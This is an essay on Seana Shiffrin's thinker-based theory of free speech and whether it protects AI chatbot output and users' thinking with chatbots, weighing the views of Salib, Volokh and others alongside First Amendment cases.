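# Seana Shiffrin's thinker-based theory of free speech and AI output

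## Shiffrin's argument that free speech protects thinking

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that freedom of speech exists chiefly to protect people as thinkers, which means protecting the free development and operation of each person's mind. Most theories of free speech start with people who want to speak or listen, while her thinker-based theory starts with the thinker, who does both. Generative AI is an awkward case for this theory because people use a chatbot's text to think with, though no person composed it. Shiffrin set out her position between 2011 and 2019, before chatbots came into wide use, and she was writing about human speech. Readers therefore have to work out from her reasons whether the theory protects AI output, people's use of chatbots, both or neither.

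In the United States, the legal question falls under the First Amendment, which forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. The amendment restrains legislatures, officials, public schools and courts, but not a private company that sets rules for its own website or chatbot. Judges have built a large body of doctrine about what the amendment applies to (coverage) and which restrictions it defeats (protection). Shiffrin's theory is a moral one. In *Methodology in Free Speech Theory*, Shiffrin (2011) distinguishes theories that make sense of existing case law from theories that supply an ideal standard for judging it, and she offers the latter. Without such a standard, she argues, a reader of the cases ends up giving weight to accidents, such as which disputes happened to reach a court and how recently a judge cited the result. So if her theory conflicts with a Supreme Court decision,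 that may mean the Court was wrong. In 2010, for example, the Court upheld a ban on assisting designated terrorist groups, even by advising them how to petition the United Nations, a ruling that Shiffrin (2011) calls a howler in *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, her main statement of the theory.

### What the rival theories leave out

Speaker-based theories ground free speech in the interests of those who express themselves, and listener-based theories ground it in the interests of those who receive expression. Truth theories justify open debate as a way of finding out what is true, while democracy theories justify it on the ground that citizens cannot govern themselves without discussing public affairs. Shiffrin accepts many of the values behind these theories, but she objects that each starts from one thing a mind does and accounts for the rest only later or indirectly.

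A private diary adds nothing to public debate, and only its author reads it. A democracy theorist can defend protecting it only indirectly. They might argue that a state that polices private writing would also frighten people out of political speech, or that private reflection later feeds public discussion. Shiffrin finds this defense far too indirect for something so basic. She notes with some astonishment that Robert Post, a leading democracy theorist, thinks it a close call whether even a family's conversation about presidential politics deserves protection as public discourse. A listener-based theory also fits the diary badly, because a diary matters for what writing does for the writer.

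Abstract art raises the same problem. Post argues that art is part of the process by which a society works out what it believes. Shiffrin replies that this justifies access to an art form only after someone has developed it, and gives no independent support to the person developing it. In her view, Stravinsky's right to compose *The Rite of Spring* and an audience's right to hear it should not depend on whether the work makes people democrats or fascists.

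In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed the Millian principle, which limits the reasons a government may give for restricting expression. Under the principle, a government may not justify a restriction by citing the harm of people coming to hold false beliefs, or harmful acts that people commit because speech convinced them the acts were worth doing. Shiffrin is sympathetic to the principle but notes that it governs only restrictions on expression, so it does not directly cover thought control, such as a government instilling beliefs by compulsion or subliminal manipulation. It also does not directly cover a government that suppresses speech for fear of the emotions it will stir up, because the principle deals only with beliefs and judgments.

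She also thinks her theory assumes less than Ed Baker's speaker-oriented view, which bases free speech on people's authority to govern their own lives. A rightfully detained prisoner has lost much of that authority but still has a mind, and in Shiffrin's view still has the moral right to free speech.

Shiffrin's argument behind these cases is that people would not care so much about the products of minds, whether votes or discoveries, unless the minds themselves mattered. She presses this hardest against theories that base free speech on democracy. Defending democracy as the lesser evil hardly explains why people are so strongly attached to free speech. A more inspiring defence will mention that citizens deserve control over their own minds and lives, but this gives their thoughts about death or friendship as good a claim to protection as their thoughts about taxes. She exempts the political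 philosopher Joshua Cohen, whose democratic theory is broader, from most of this criticism. She objects, however, that he defends personal expression by appeal to the speaker's substantial reasons for it, when much of what people say and draw is banal and has no weaker a claim to protection for that.

### The interests of a thinker

Shiffrin assumes that most human beings have significant though imperfect capacities for reason, emotion, perception and sentience, and that having and using these capacities is the core of what people value about themselves. She uses "thinker" to mean a person regarded as having these capacities, whether speaking, listening or reflecting alone. She defends the premise only briefly because she does not find it especially controversial. She adds that children and people with dementia, whose capacities are partial, share the interest in developing and using them.

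From the premise Shiffrin derives eight interests, which she admits overlap and may not be complete:

- Thinking well: developing the ability to take in reasons and facts, and to respond to them properly in deciding what to believe and what to do.
- Grasping the truth about oneself, including the contents of one's own mind, and about one's surroundings.
- Using the imagination to explore what does not exist, including what could not.
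- Becoming a distinctive individual, with a personality and a perspective of one's own.
- Moral agency, which takes the knowledge, character and intentions that a person needs in order to do what morality requires.
- Responding authentically, which means forming thoughts free, in the main and over the long term, of distortive influence. By this she means outside forces that largely script where a person's thinking goes, as opposed to the reasons and features of the world to which the person is responding. The same interest covers choosing when, and to whom, to reveal one's thoughts.
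- Living among other autonomous people who have the chance to develop their own minds.
- Recognition by others for the person one is, and decent moral treatment from them.

The item on authenticity sets a fairly high bar for distortion. A friend who persuades someone to change jobs by pointing out real advantages has given that person reasons, and even a friend who exaggerates once has not scripted the course of that person's mind.

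### Why thinkers need speech

Having these interests does not yet show that anyone needs to talk. Shiffrin fills the gap in four steps.

Shiffrin starts from the fact that minds are opaque to one another. Watching people gives only a rough idea of what they think, and what makes someone a distinctive person is largely the detail. Speech, along with pictures and music, is the only precise way to convey that detail to others. If nobody knows someone in this way, nobody can fully respect them as the individual they are. Practice at communicating also trains a skill that morality requires, since a speaker has to work out what the hearer already knows and can follow.

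Shiffrin suspects that nobody can develop a complex mental life without externalizing thoughts, which means putting them into words, images or sound so that the thinker or others can examine them. Externalizing a thought lets a person see what it is and then endorse, reject or change it. For many people, some thoughts become fully identifiable only in this way, and some do not form at all until the person tries to state them. Anyone following a long chain of reasoning also has to write down the early parts to remember them while working on the later ones. So speech can help form a thought as well as report a finished one. This is a psychological claim, and Shiffrin puts it cautiously ("I suspect", "for many people"). In this modest form it seems hard to deny, and it is enough to show why a ban on writing could also be a ban on thinking.

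People also need speech to correct their beliefs. To arrive at true beliefs, they need others' knowledge and others' reactions to what they believe. A critic can respond helpfully only to a belief stated with some precision, and needs speech to respond. This holds even for beliefs about oneself. People who deceive themselves often find out from friends who point to conduct that does not match their account of themselves.

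The last step in Shiffrin's argument concerns moral agency. To treat people well, we must know something of their reasons, aims and needs, and to appreciate what they do, something of their motives. This requires access to their minds on terms they choose. Shiffrin also argues that a just society depends on citizens with developed moral capacities, which gives it grounds to protect speech constitutionally, in addition to the respect it owes each person.

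None of these steps depends on what the speech is about. Shiffrin's theory gives talk about politics the same foundational protection as talk about a medical diagnosis, the existence of God or one's feelings for a friend. It protects music and pictures on the same basis as words, because not every thought can be put into words. The main exception is that Shiffrin gives weaker protection to the commercial speech of business corporations.

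Shiffrin takes research on solitary confinement as partial confirmation that thinkers need interlocutors. Reviews of this research describe prisoners who hallucinate, grow paranoid and in many cases become psychotic, and who lose emotional control and the ability to deal with other people. She admits that prisoners in solitary lack much besides conversation, including control over their lives, other kinds of contact and ordinary perceptual access to the world. But she replies that most other prisoners also lack control and broad access to the world, and they do not deteriorate to the same degree, so the loss of regular two-way communication seems to cause the damage.

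The comparison helps, but it cannot show that the lack of conversation alone causes the harm, because prisoners in the general population also have company, touch and something to look at. Even if isolation from all conversation destroys minds, losing one topic or one medium may not do similar harm. Shiffrin claims only that restricting expression "lies on a spectrum" with solitary confinement. The evidence is good reason to think people need to talk with somebody, but it is much weaker support for a right to say any particular thing.

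### Why speech in particular

People exercise their autonomy in many ways, such as choosing a trade or driving too fast, and governments regulate most of them. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer had argued that anyone who defends free speech by appeal to autonomy must therefore show why speech is special. Shiffrin thinks speech is special but denies that her case depends on this, and she regards it as a strength that her theory also supports rights of intimacy and association.

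Part of the reason is that speech is more precise than other conduct. An explanation of why someone's conduct was wrong conveys more than a punch in the nose. A law against punching still lets an angry person describe the anger at any length, whereas a law against describing it leaves the person isolated with it. The other part is that speech can be tentative. A speaker can preface an idea with "maybe", qualify it and take it back, which isn't possible with a punch. Speech therefore lets people test a thought before they commit themselves or act. People must also remain free to discuss acts that the law rightly forbids, because otherwise nobody could reconsider whether the law was right.

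Shiffrin's claim is a general one, and she does not draw a sharp line between speech and action. She grants that one can humiliate a person merely by speaking, and that violence may occasionally convey the depth of someone's anger better than words.

### Three ways to violate free speech, and the flag salute

Shiffrin gives three ways in which a law or government act can be inconsistent with valuing the free development and operation of the mind. It may, on its face, ban or try to ban that development and operation, or the activities and materials they require. Its effects may interfere with them objectionably. Or its rationale may be inconsistent with valuing their protection. Any one of these is enough, so a law with harmless wording and little effect can still violate free speech because of why the government adopted it.

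*West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) shows what the last of these adds. The Supreme Court held that public schools could not compel pupils to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. Most people agree with the result, but the usual theories do not easily explain it. A pledge that everyone knows is compulsory takes nothing away from listeners. It burdens the child as a speaker, but the child can disown the words afterwards, and no reasonable onlooker will take them as evidence of what the child believes. Shiffrin concedes that having to correct a false impression is a burden, and that in a hostile town it might be dangerous. But she doubts that this fully accounts for the right, which should hold in friendly towns too.

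Shiffrin objects to what the school is trying to do to the child's mind. In her view, it makes pupils say the pledge, hear it, and act as if they mean it so that they will accept the message without using their own judgment. It does this through repetition, a lack of openness, and pressure on sincerity, because children who want to mean what they say may come to believe what they must say every morning. Under her test, the rule fails mainly because of its rationale and, she believes, potentially because of its effect. A court would not need proof that any child's opinions had changed, since the government's purpose is enough to condemn the rule.

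Shiffrin's focus on thinking also shapes her view of association. She sees groups as places where people form their opinions, whereas speaker-based theories tend to treat them as a way to express opinions their members already hold. On her view, a law can damage how members form opinions even if it leaves the group's official message unchanged.

*A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* is also the title of the third chapter of Shiffrin's 2014 book *Speech Matters*. The book extends the subject from the foundations of a legal right to what Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, calls a free-speech culture, which has social as well as legal parts. It also connects the theory to a demanding account of sincerity. On this account, the fundamental right does not cover lies because they do not externalize what the liar thinks.

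### Objections

The legal scholar Vincent Blasi, who had earlier written with Shiffrin about *Barnette*, questions whether her theory serves everyone equally. Conventional autonomy theories appeal to dignity and choice, in which everyone has a stake. In *Seana Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Freedom of Speech*, Blasi (2011) suspects that skills such as articulate self-presentation and undistorted introspection are most useful to imaginative, ruminative and provocative people. John Stuart Mill could answer that active minds bring progress that benefits everyone, but this answer is not open to Shiffrin because she does not argue from collective consequences. She could fairly reply that her list includes emotional and perceptual capacities and basic moral competence, and that most people who break down in solitary confinement are not intellectuals. Blasi gives his own objection limited weight, since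 nobody can measure how the benefits of free speech are distributed. He also singles out sincerity as something everyone needs equally, though he doubts that law does much to promote it, so the emphasis on sincerity in Shiffrin's 2014 book suits his concern rather well.

Blasi's second misgiving matters more to him and is harder to answer. Shiffrin considers it a strength of her theory that so many goods depend on the capacities it protects, but Blasi asks why that is a merit in a constitutional right. Protecting infuriating speech is politically difficult and causes social harm, so he would use the First Amendment sparingly, like an antibiotic, against specific dangers. Shiffrin can answer that she is describing what makes speech worth protecting and that courts may need narrower rules, but this answer doesn't supply those rules.

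James Weinstein, another democracy theorist, praises Shiffrin's account of the interests at stake and thinks it explains the protection of abstract art better than its rivals do. But in *Seana Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Theory of Free Speech* (2011), he predicts that in practice her theory would dilute the rigorous protection American courts give to political dissent, and he regrets her lack of interest in fitting the case law. Barendt (2019), in *Thoughts on a Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom Of Speech*, also finds the theory weak on political discourse. Shiffrin replied to Barendt that a legal system can protect dissenters more strongly without ranking their speech as more valuable. Because dissenters criticize powerful people who can retaliate, the law may give dissenters extra protection. The same reasoning supports making it harder for public figures than for private persons to win a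 defamation suit. This is a good answer to the charge of dilution, but it makes the extra protection depend on contingent facts about power. Shiffrin had faulted democracy theories for defending art on contingent grounds, though in that case the basic protection depended on them.

Scanlon (2011) makes the most fundamental criticisms, in *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*. By then he had given up the Millian principle, partly because it would have ruled out laws against false advertising. He finds Shiffrin's theory "unhelpfully monistic and high-minded". He argues that people want true beliefs for many reasons, most of them unrelated to self-development, just as people who campaign usually do so because they want their candidate to win. Shiffrin could reply that she speaks of the mind's operation as well as its development, and that her list includes knowledge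 of one's surroundings. Scanlon anticipates this reply and says that the theory, read so broadly, is less unified than it seemed, which he considers an improvement.

Scanlon next asks how far the right extends. A ban on educating girls plainly fails Shiffrin's test, but it is less clear whether failing to fund schools, or to give citizens access to official documents, fails it too. A government that neglects education to keep the masses docile seems to fail because of its rationale, but it is unclear whether one that merely prefers low taxes does. The answers depend on what "objectionably" means and what counts as valuing the protection of minds, and the 2011 article defines neither. Shiffrin later supplied part of an answer. She would first imagine that everyone understood a restriction and obeyed it voluntarily, and ask whether it would still abridge free speech. A ban on criticizing the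 government would. If a restriction passes this first test, she would then ask whether real officials could enforce it without abuse or intimidation. She also accepts limits on threats, harassment, fraud, criminal conspiracy and incitement. But her answer addresses only restrictions, while Scanlon's question about schools and documents concerns what a government fails to provide.

Finally, Scanlon suspects that Shiffrin's theory is really a theory of freedom of thought rather than of free speech. The objection to government meddling with minds applies to all thought, whereas the reasons to protect speech depend on what is said. Political argument matters a great deal, insulting the neighbours matters little, and instructions to a criminal accomplice deserve no protection, though all three externalize something in the speaker's mind. Shiffrin's best reply is the externalization argument, which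 holds that if some thoughts take shape only when expressed, a government cannot control speech and leave thinking free. This reply works for diaries, first drafts and late-night conversations, but not for the instructions to the accomplice, because the speaker's thought was complete before he spoke.

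## Whether AI output expresses anyone's thoughts

Shiffrin's theory protects both diaries and symphonies because they put somebody's thoughts into a form that people can examine. AI output reads like speech, but it is not obvious whose thoughts it contains, if anyone's. Legal scholars have argued for and against attributing them to the AI system, to the company that built it and to the user who typed the prompt. Output that expresses nobody's thoughts might still deserve protection under its readers' right to receive it, but that is a separate question.

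### The AI system

Law professors Massaro and Norton argued in *Siri-ously?* (2016) that free speech theory and doctrine pose "surprisingly few barriers" to covering speech by an AI, even one with no identifiable human creator behind it. They were discussing strong AI, hypothetical machines that can actually think. A year later, in *Siri-ously 2.0*, Massaro, Norton and Kaminski explained that courts and scholars increasingly justify free speech by its value to listeners or by the need to limit government power. Neither justification requires a human speaker. A voter can learn from a machine's argument, and a government that censors the machine is still deciding what voters may read.

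Norton concedes in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018) that it does matter who the speaker is if speech matters because speakers express themselves autonomously. She and Massaro had predicted that AI would force defenders of that view to say who counts as a speaker. Bartow, in *Could There Be Free Speech for Electronic Sheep?* (2017), thought Ed Baker would have challenged them to put human liberty at the center. Shiffrin's theory faces the same demand as Baker's, because a theory that starts from thinkers needs an account of what a thinker is.

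Under current American law, the system is the easiest of the three candidates to dismiss. Salib, who argues against all three in the 2024 article *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, points out that everything Massaro and Norton say about AI is already true of Belgians, who contribute to democratic culture, seek the truth and have autonomy worth respecting. Yet the Supreme Court has held that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. Nonhumans also lack these rights, and a federal appeals court once ruled that a talking cat is not a person under the Bill of Rights. Salib adds that extending rights to AI would raise puzzles that no earlier extension has raised, such as how many votes to give a system that anyone can copy.

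The example of the Belgians doesn't help in applying Shiffrin's theory, because hers is a moral theory and a Belgian is as much a thinker as an American. The example of the cat is more relevant, but only because of what cats can and cannot think.

Shiffrin writes about human agents throughout, but she values them for their capacities, including sentience, and that reason doesn't depend on species. So a nonhuman with the same capacities ought to have the same interests. She also counts people whose capacities are partial, but this probably doesn't extend to a chatbot that reasons well and feels nothing, because she is talking about agents who already have a stake in how their minds develop. A chess program plays better after an upgrade, but it is hard to see how the upgrade is good for the program. Without sentience, or something else that makes its own condition matter to it, a system could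 have impressive abilities but none of the interests that Shiffrin derives from them.

The law professors Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik hold that AI output contains no ideas or thoughts, because a model merely learns to produce text that statistically resembles its training data. Salib replies that models form generalizations and apply them to problems that were not in the data, so they do more than repeat that data. He is right, and this goes some way toward meeting Shiffrin's requirement of rational capacity. He is agnostic about consciousness. Neuroscientists cannot yet say which physical processes produce it, some philosophers doubt that they ever will, and others think it is an illusion even in humans. Salib's legal argument works whether or not models are conscious, but Shiffrin's theory depends on the answer because sentience is one of the capacities it starts from.

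To count as a thinker under the theory, a system would have to be sentient, or at least able to fare well or badly. It would need thoughts of its own to express in its output. It would also need an individual perspective that lasts long enough to develop, and it is unclear what that would mean for a model running in thousands of conversations at once. Finally, it would have to form its thoughts mainly in response to reasons, without its developer scripting most of them. Training alone would not disqualify it, since parents shape their children's values too.

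Asking the system would not settle the matter. A friend's statement that she is grieving is good evidence that she is, but a model that has learned from human writing can produce the same sentence whether or not it grieves. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, say that, as best they can tell, AI programs "have no self to express". That is a reasonable working assumption about current systems, though nobody has shown it to be true.

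### The company

Volokh and his co-authors think the AI company has a plausible free speech claim. The First Amendment protects corporate speech, and the company chooses the training data and uses human feedback to reward some answers and discourage others. They argue that the chatbot's output is indirectly the company's attempt to give users the most reliable answers, much as a publisher sets up a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. They see no reason to treat the company differently because it uses algorithms and training instead of reporters.

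Volokh and colleagues also doubt their own argument. Firing an employee affects what a corporation later says, yet nobody thinks the First Amendment should protect every firing. The people who train a model have often neither written nor seen a given output. The legal scholar Dan Burk compares AI output to patterns in clouds, where people find meaning that nobody put there. Against this, Volokh and colleagues note that developers build models to generate content that people understand, and that a small group may carefully craft a model to reflect its own views. They conclude that the question is hard and that users' rights may make it unnecessary to answer. Salib attributes to them the view that output is often the creator's speech, which is a firmer claim than they make.

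The Supreme Court has since given AI companies a better analogy. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted content moderation by large social media platforms. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws applied to. But the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to improve the balance of views. An AI company makes similar choices when it decides which requests its chatbot will refuse or how it will handle questions about abortion.

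The analogy is weaker for the text itself, because an editor chooses among things that people have written, whereas a chatbot composes something new that nobody at the company has read. The majority also declined to rule on feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behavior. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful posts and let it decide which posts are hateful. A company therefore has a decent argument under *Moody* for its rules about output, but a much less certain one for each sentence its model produces.

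Salib, who wrote before the ruling, denies that the sentences are the company's speech. He starts from video games, which the Court treats as their makers' speech because they can carry ideas from maker to player. In *Papers, Please*, the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. The game would not have conveyed its designer's ideas if random scenes had shown totalitarian rule as humane, so the designer had to keep the scenes consistent with those ideas. The makers of a large language model instead want a system that can produce text about almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which probably nobody at OpenAI has a view. When an output happens to match what its makers believe, Salib compares it to a stopped clock showing the right time.

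Salib also argues from how models are trained. Nobody writes the rules by which a model produces text, because the model learns them from data. Even GPT-3, an early system, trained on the equivalent of several hundred billion words, and it needed data on that scale to write coherently at all. Anyone who wants a model to convey one message must therefore first build one that can convey every message. Developers can then train it toward chosen values, but Salib thinks this is too imprecise to control what it says. A model with Buddhist values would still talk about the weather and the history of the Yucatan. Similarly, if a child whose mother taught her to be kind says that she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom the mother can't stand, the remark is the child's own.

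Salib's argument works well for output about corn rootworms, where nobody chose the message. It works less well where a company has trained its model to take a definite position, or to give nearly the same refusal every time, because then somebody did choose the message. The comparison to a child is also misleading. A child's words are hers because she has a mind of her own, and whether a model has one is the point in dispute. If it has none, the analogy gives no reason to attribute the words to the model, though they may still be nobody's.

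Shiffrin would be skeptical of the company for the same reasons she gives weaker protection to commercial speech and to business corporations outside the press. Such speech does not directly reveal any individual's mind. She also argues, in a milder version of Baker's view, that competition and a company's narrow aims distort what it says so strongly that nobody can safely presume it is sincere. She allows that some people in business are true believers, and that thinkers have an interest in corporate speech when it informs them about the world. But its purpose is often to create a desire, and then they learn little from it. Individual advocates also try to change the world, but they exercise moral judgment in doing so about what people should think and do. On her view, governments may therefore often treat the regulation of corporate speech as ordinary economic regulation, provided their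 reasons are consistent with valuing free minds.

This category is wider than its nearest equivalent in American law, which gives advertising reduced protection but gives a corporation's political speech full protection. Volokh and his co-authors see little reason to apply the advertising rules to output unrelated to advertising. On Shiffrin's view, a chatbot's answer about tax policy could still get weaker protection, to the extent that the claim to protection rests on the company's interests.

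A company might reply that it has trained its model to follow values its staff sincerely hold. Anthropic, for example, has trained models on a written "constitution" of principles for how to respond. The people who wrote it externalized their thoughts as any writer does, and Shiffrin's theory gives them a strong claim to write and publish it. But a model's advice about a leaking roof reveals little of what they think, even if the advice is honest and polite because they wanted it to be. They also chose the principles while working for a business that has to sell the product. Their commitment to the values partly answers the worry about sincerity, but the millions of answers they never see are still not their thoughts.

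The claim that AI output expresses someone's thoughts is more plausible for a person outside the market. Suppose a retired teacher trains a small model on her own essays, tests its answers about schooling and corrects any she disagrees with. Profit does not drive her choices, and the answers come close to what she thinks. Shiffrin's reasons for weaker protection mostly do not apply to her, and Salib's argument from breadth is also weaker.

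### The user

Suppose a retired bus driver has died and his two children each want to give a eulogy. Ana types one line asking a chatbot for a eulogy for her father, who drove a bus and loved fishing, and accepts the result. Tom spends three evenings working on his with a chatbot. He types out memories, including the night his father stopped the bus to walk a drunk passenger home. He rejects a draft that calls his father gentle, because his father wasn't, and while explaining this he realizes that he admired his father's stubbornness. He throws out two more drafts and rewrites most of the last.

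In the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view, both eulogies are the user's speech. Sunstein argued in 2023 that when government forbids people to create or use such material, it is regulating a person who uses AI as an instrument. For him, it is irrelevant that AI generated the text. He was discussing a law aimed at particular viewpoints, where the danger of censorship is plain, but his reasoning applies equally to one prompt and thirty. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) similarly argues that denying protection removes human agency from a new form of communication.

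Salib argues that a chatbot's output becomes the user's speech only when the user adopts it. When the chatbot produces Ana's eulogy, she is like someone who has asked a friend to write a poem. If the text wrongly says that her father never raised his voice, Ana has made no mistake, because she has asserted nothing. Once she reads it aloud at the funeral, the words become her speech. Tom's longer prompts do not change the status of the drafts. Salib treats the chatbot as a co-author whose suggestions become Tom's speech only when Tom puts them in his text. His main exception is software that repeats a user's words or merely tidies them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also extends protection to human speech that someone amplifies through a model, but holds that intention makes something speech and that having a listener is not enough.

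The externalization argument distinguishes the two children earlier, during the writing. Ana put very little of her mind into words, so producing the text was hardly an act of her thinking. If she recognizes her father in it and means every sentence when she reads it, as mourners mean a poem by someone else, the reading still has a good claim to protection. Tom was externalizing his thoughts from the first evening. Through his memories, objections and changes, he put his thoughts where he could examine them, and his thought about stubbornness took shape as he tried to say what was wrong with a draft. On Shiffrin's account, that activity deserves protection even if he never gives the speech.

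Not all of the chatbot's sentences become Tom's thoughts. He may keep a phrase because it sounds good and he is tired. He and Ana differ in degree, and Salib's line is much easier to apply because a court could hardly measure that difference without reading through Tom's chat history.

But Salib's line also misses how restricting a chatbot can interfere with its user's thinking. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to produce criticism of the police, and Tom's father was once beaten by officers. Tom may still type out the story and tell it at the funeral, but the chatbot cannot help him draft that part. Salib would say that the state has regulated a tool and burdened Tom's speech only indirectly. On Shiffrin's theory, the state has interfered while Tom was working out what he thought, and for a reason that no government may have.

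### What Salib would still protect

Despite his title, Salib gives AI output some First Amendment protection. He divides what the amendment covers into a core of protected speech and a penumbra of things that help people speak. He argues that output belongs in the penumbra, either because people have an interest in listening to it or because it is a tool for making their own speech. When only listening is at stake, he thinks a legitimate, good-faith reason is generally enough to justify a restriction. He would apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on tools. The government would have to show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, fit the law reasonably well to that interest, and leave people ample other ways to communicate.

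Salib favors the lower standard because it leaves room for safety laws. Users often find ways around a model's safeguards, so he would let regulators act when a model explains how to make tear gas, rather than wait until it explains how to make the nerve agent VX. He would not let them ban chemistry lessons. A court applying strict scrutiny might strike down a law with that safety margin. He is also unsure whether government could single out a viewpoint, even in output that is nobody's protected speech, because doing so would distort what listeners can hear to serve a political orthodoxy. Volokh and colleagues would go further and protect AI programs as fully as the internet.

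Salib supports his division with free speech theory, but he considers only democracy, autonomy and the search for truth, and does not discuss Shiffrin in that section. He argues that a law against an idea applies however the idea is expressed, whereas a law against one tool leaves others available. Tom, for example, could have used a pencil. Shiffrin has less reason to rank tools below speech, because her test also rules out bans on the materials that thinking requires, which surely include paper. Chatbots are harder to call necessary, since people could think without them before 2022, so her objection to a restriction on output would more often rest on the restriction's effects or the government's reasons for it. A rule against nerve-agent recipes could pass that test, but the rule protecting the police from criticism would fail it, whichever category the output belonged to.

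Volokh and his co-authors cite Shiffrin in a footnote to their discussion of listeners. They accept that a theory built on the interests of thinkers would exclude AI programs and might exclude AI companies, but they reply that the people reading the output are thinkers too.

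## Whether users have a free speech right to think with a chatbot

Even if a chatbot's output is nobody's speech, a law against it may interfere with a user's thinking. Users write prompts and read the answers, and over several rounds some work out a thought they did not have at the start. Shiffrin's reasons for protecting speech apply differently to each of these activities, and most easily to writing the prompt.

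### Writing the prompt

A prompt consists of the user's own words, so the thoughts in it are clearly the user's. Many prompts resemble the diaries that Shiffrin wants protected directly. Somebody who types "I think I married the wrong person" is probably not trying to persuade anyone, and may only want to see how the sentence looks. Like a diary, a prompt can also be what Shiffrin calls a "workshop-like space" for tentative ideas. Most prompts are more mundane, but on her view a request for help with a spreadsheet doesn't lose protection for that reason.

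Prompts are less private than diaries because they usually go to a company's computers, where employees or the police may be able to read them. In her 2019 reply to critics, Shiffrin writes that the free thinker "must have privacy and control over what to reveal". So a law that made chatbot companies report users who ask about atheism would violate this requirement, even if it let people ask whatever they liked.

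Protecting the prompt, however, does little to support a right to use chatbots. If a state bans chatbots, everyone can still write the same sentence in a notebook. They lose only the reply, so the case for that right has to rest mainly on what the reply does for them.

### Reading the answer

American law protects readers through the First Amendment right to receive information and ideas, whatever their source. The leading case is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A 1962 statute required the Post Office to hold back unsealed foreign mail that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and destroyed the item unless the addressee returned the card within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, who published pamphlets, sued after officials detained his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Post Office replied that it would treat the lawsuit as a sign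 that he wanted communist propaganda.

Lamont could have received his magazine by returning the card, but Justice William O. Douglas held for the Court that the government may not make people ask officials for their mail. He thought a schoolteacher without tenure might fear that requesting something the government had condemned would "invite disaster." In a concurring opinion, Justice William Brennan noted that the foreign governments behind such mail might have no First Amendment rights, but he thought this did not matter because the addressees were asserting their own. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* calls *Lamont* the first case to hold definitively that listeners have rights independent of any speaker's.

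Volokh and colleagues think the best argument for protecting AI output is the interest of the people who read it. They say readers can gain at least as much from a chatbot as from advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda, which the Supreme Court has protected largely for the audience's sake. They also compare chatbots to dead authors. Courts sometimes say that the dead have no constitutional rights, but living people still have a protected interest in reading Machiavelli. By the same reasoning, Volokh and colleagues would strike down a state law against AI output that criticizes the government or discusses abortion, even if the law were written to look viewpoint-neutral.

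The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had doubted that having listeners is enough for speech to be protected. In 2011 a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain foreign citizens, although some Americans presumably wanted to hear them. Volokh and his co-authors answer that the ruling rests on special rules about foreigners' part in elections and leaves *Lamont* intact. This seems right, but the *Peking Review* and *The Prince* still differ from chatbot output in a more basic way, because people wrote them.

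*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* emphasizes this difference by comparing AI output to a falling tree, whose crash is not speech even if somebody hears it. Dobson Santiago (2026) replies in *The Listener's First Amendment* that courts should ask whether the text that reached the user carried meaning, whatever produced it. The tree is a poor comparison on this point. A walker who hears the crash learns that a tree has fallen, whereas a chatbot's answer can set out an argument for the existence of God, and the reader can test each premise. The reader has an interest in that argument even if nobody meant it.

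It is a further question whether the First Amendment covers that interest. In Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI*, the historian Anne Twitty observes that American abolitionists defended the public's right to hear contested ideas as well as the right to speak, and that scholars might use this tradition to argue for protecting AI output. The legal scholar Alexander Tsesis acknowledges the argument but resists it because he thinks the amendment's core purpose is to protect human expression and self-government. But a voter who reads a chatbot's summary of a ballot measure is a human taking part in self-government, so his reason does not clearly exclude her from the amendment's protection.

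The courts have not settled the matter. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida heard a suit against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's death. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed her decision. Dobson Santiago thinks courts should begin with the user rather than the output, but worries that a right to receive speech could then defeat every regulation of a product that produces words. Dobson Santiago therefore proposes that the right cover the ideas and information a system conveys and leave its design open to regulation, but concedes that with chatbots the two are often the same.

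### Materials for thinking

A right to receive covers only information or ideas. Shiffrin's test is broader because it also protects materials "necessary" for thinking, whether or not they are speech. For example, a government that banned telescopes to stop people doubting its astronomy would plainly violate free speech as she understands it, even though a telescope expresses nobody's thoughts. So a user could still have a claim under her theory even if AI output expresses nobody's thoughts either.

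Shiffrin's theory also fits users who are working something out for themselves. Volokh and colleagues add to the right to receive speech a right to use technology to create one's own. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to film the police in public because people can use the footage to say something later, and Volokh and colleagues think chatbots deserve the same protection as cameras. This argument works for someone drafting an article, or doing research that may lead to one, but less well for someone who never intends to tell anyone what they conclude. Shiffrin's theory covers that person too, because it doesn't require a later audience.

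Read strictly, "necessary" excludes chatbots, since people can still think with books, notebooks and friends. But the strict reading excludes too much. No one's mind needs any particular novel, or the piano, yet Shiffrin surely doesn't mean that a state may ban either one as long as it allows other novels and instruments. On a looser reading, a thing qualifies if it belongs to a kind of thing that people need, but that covers almost anything that conveys information. In most users' cases, it seems better to rely on the tests of effect and rationale, which don't include the word.

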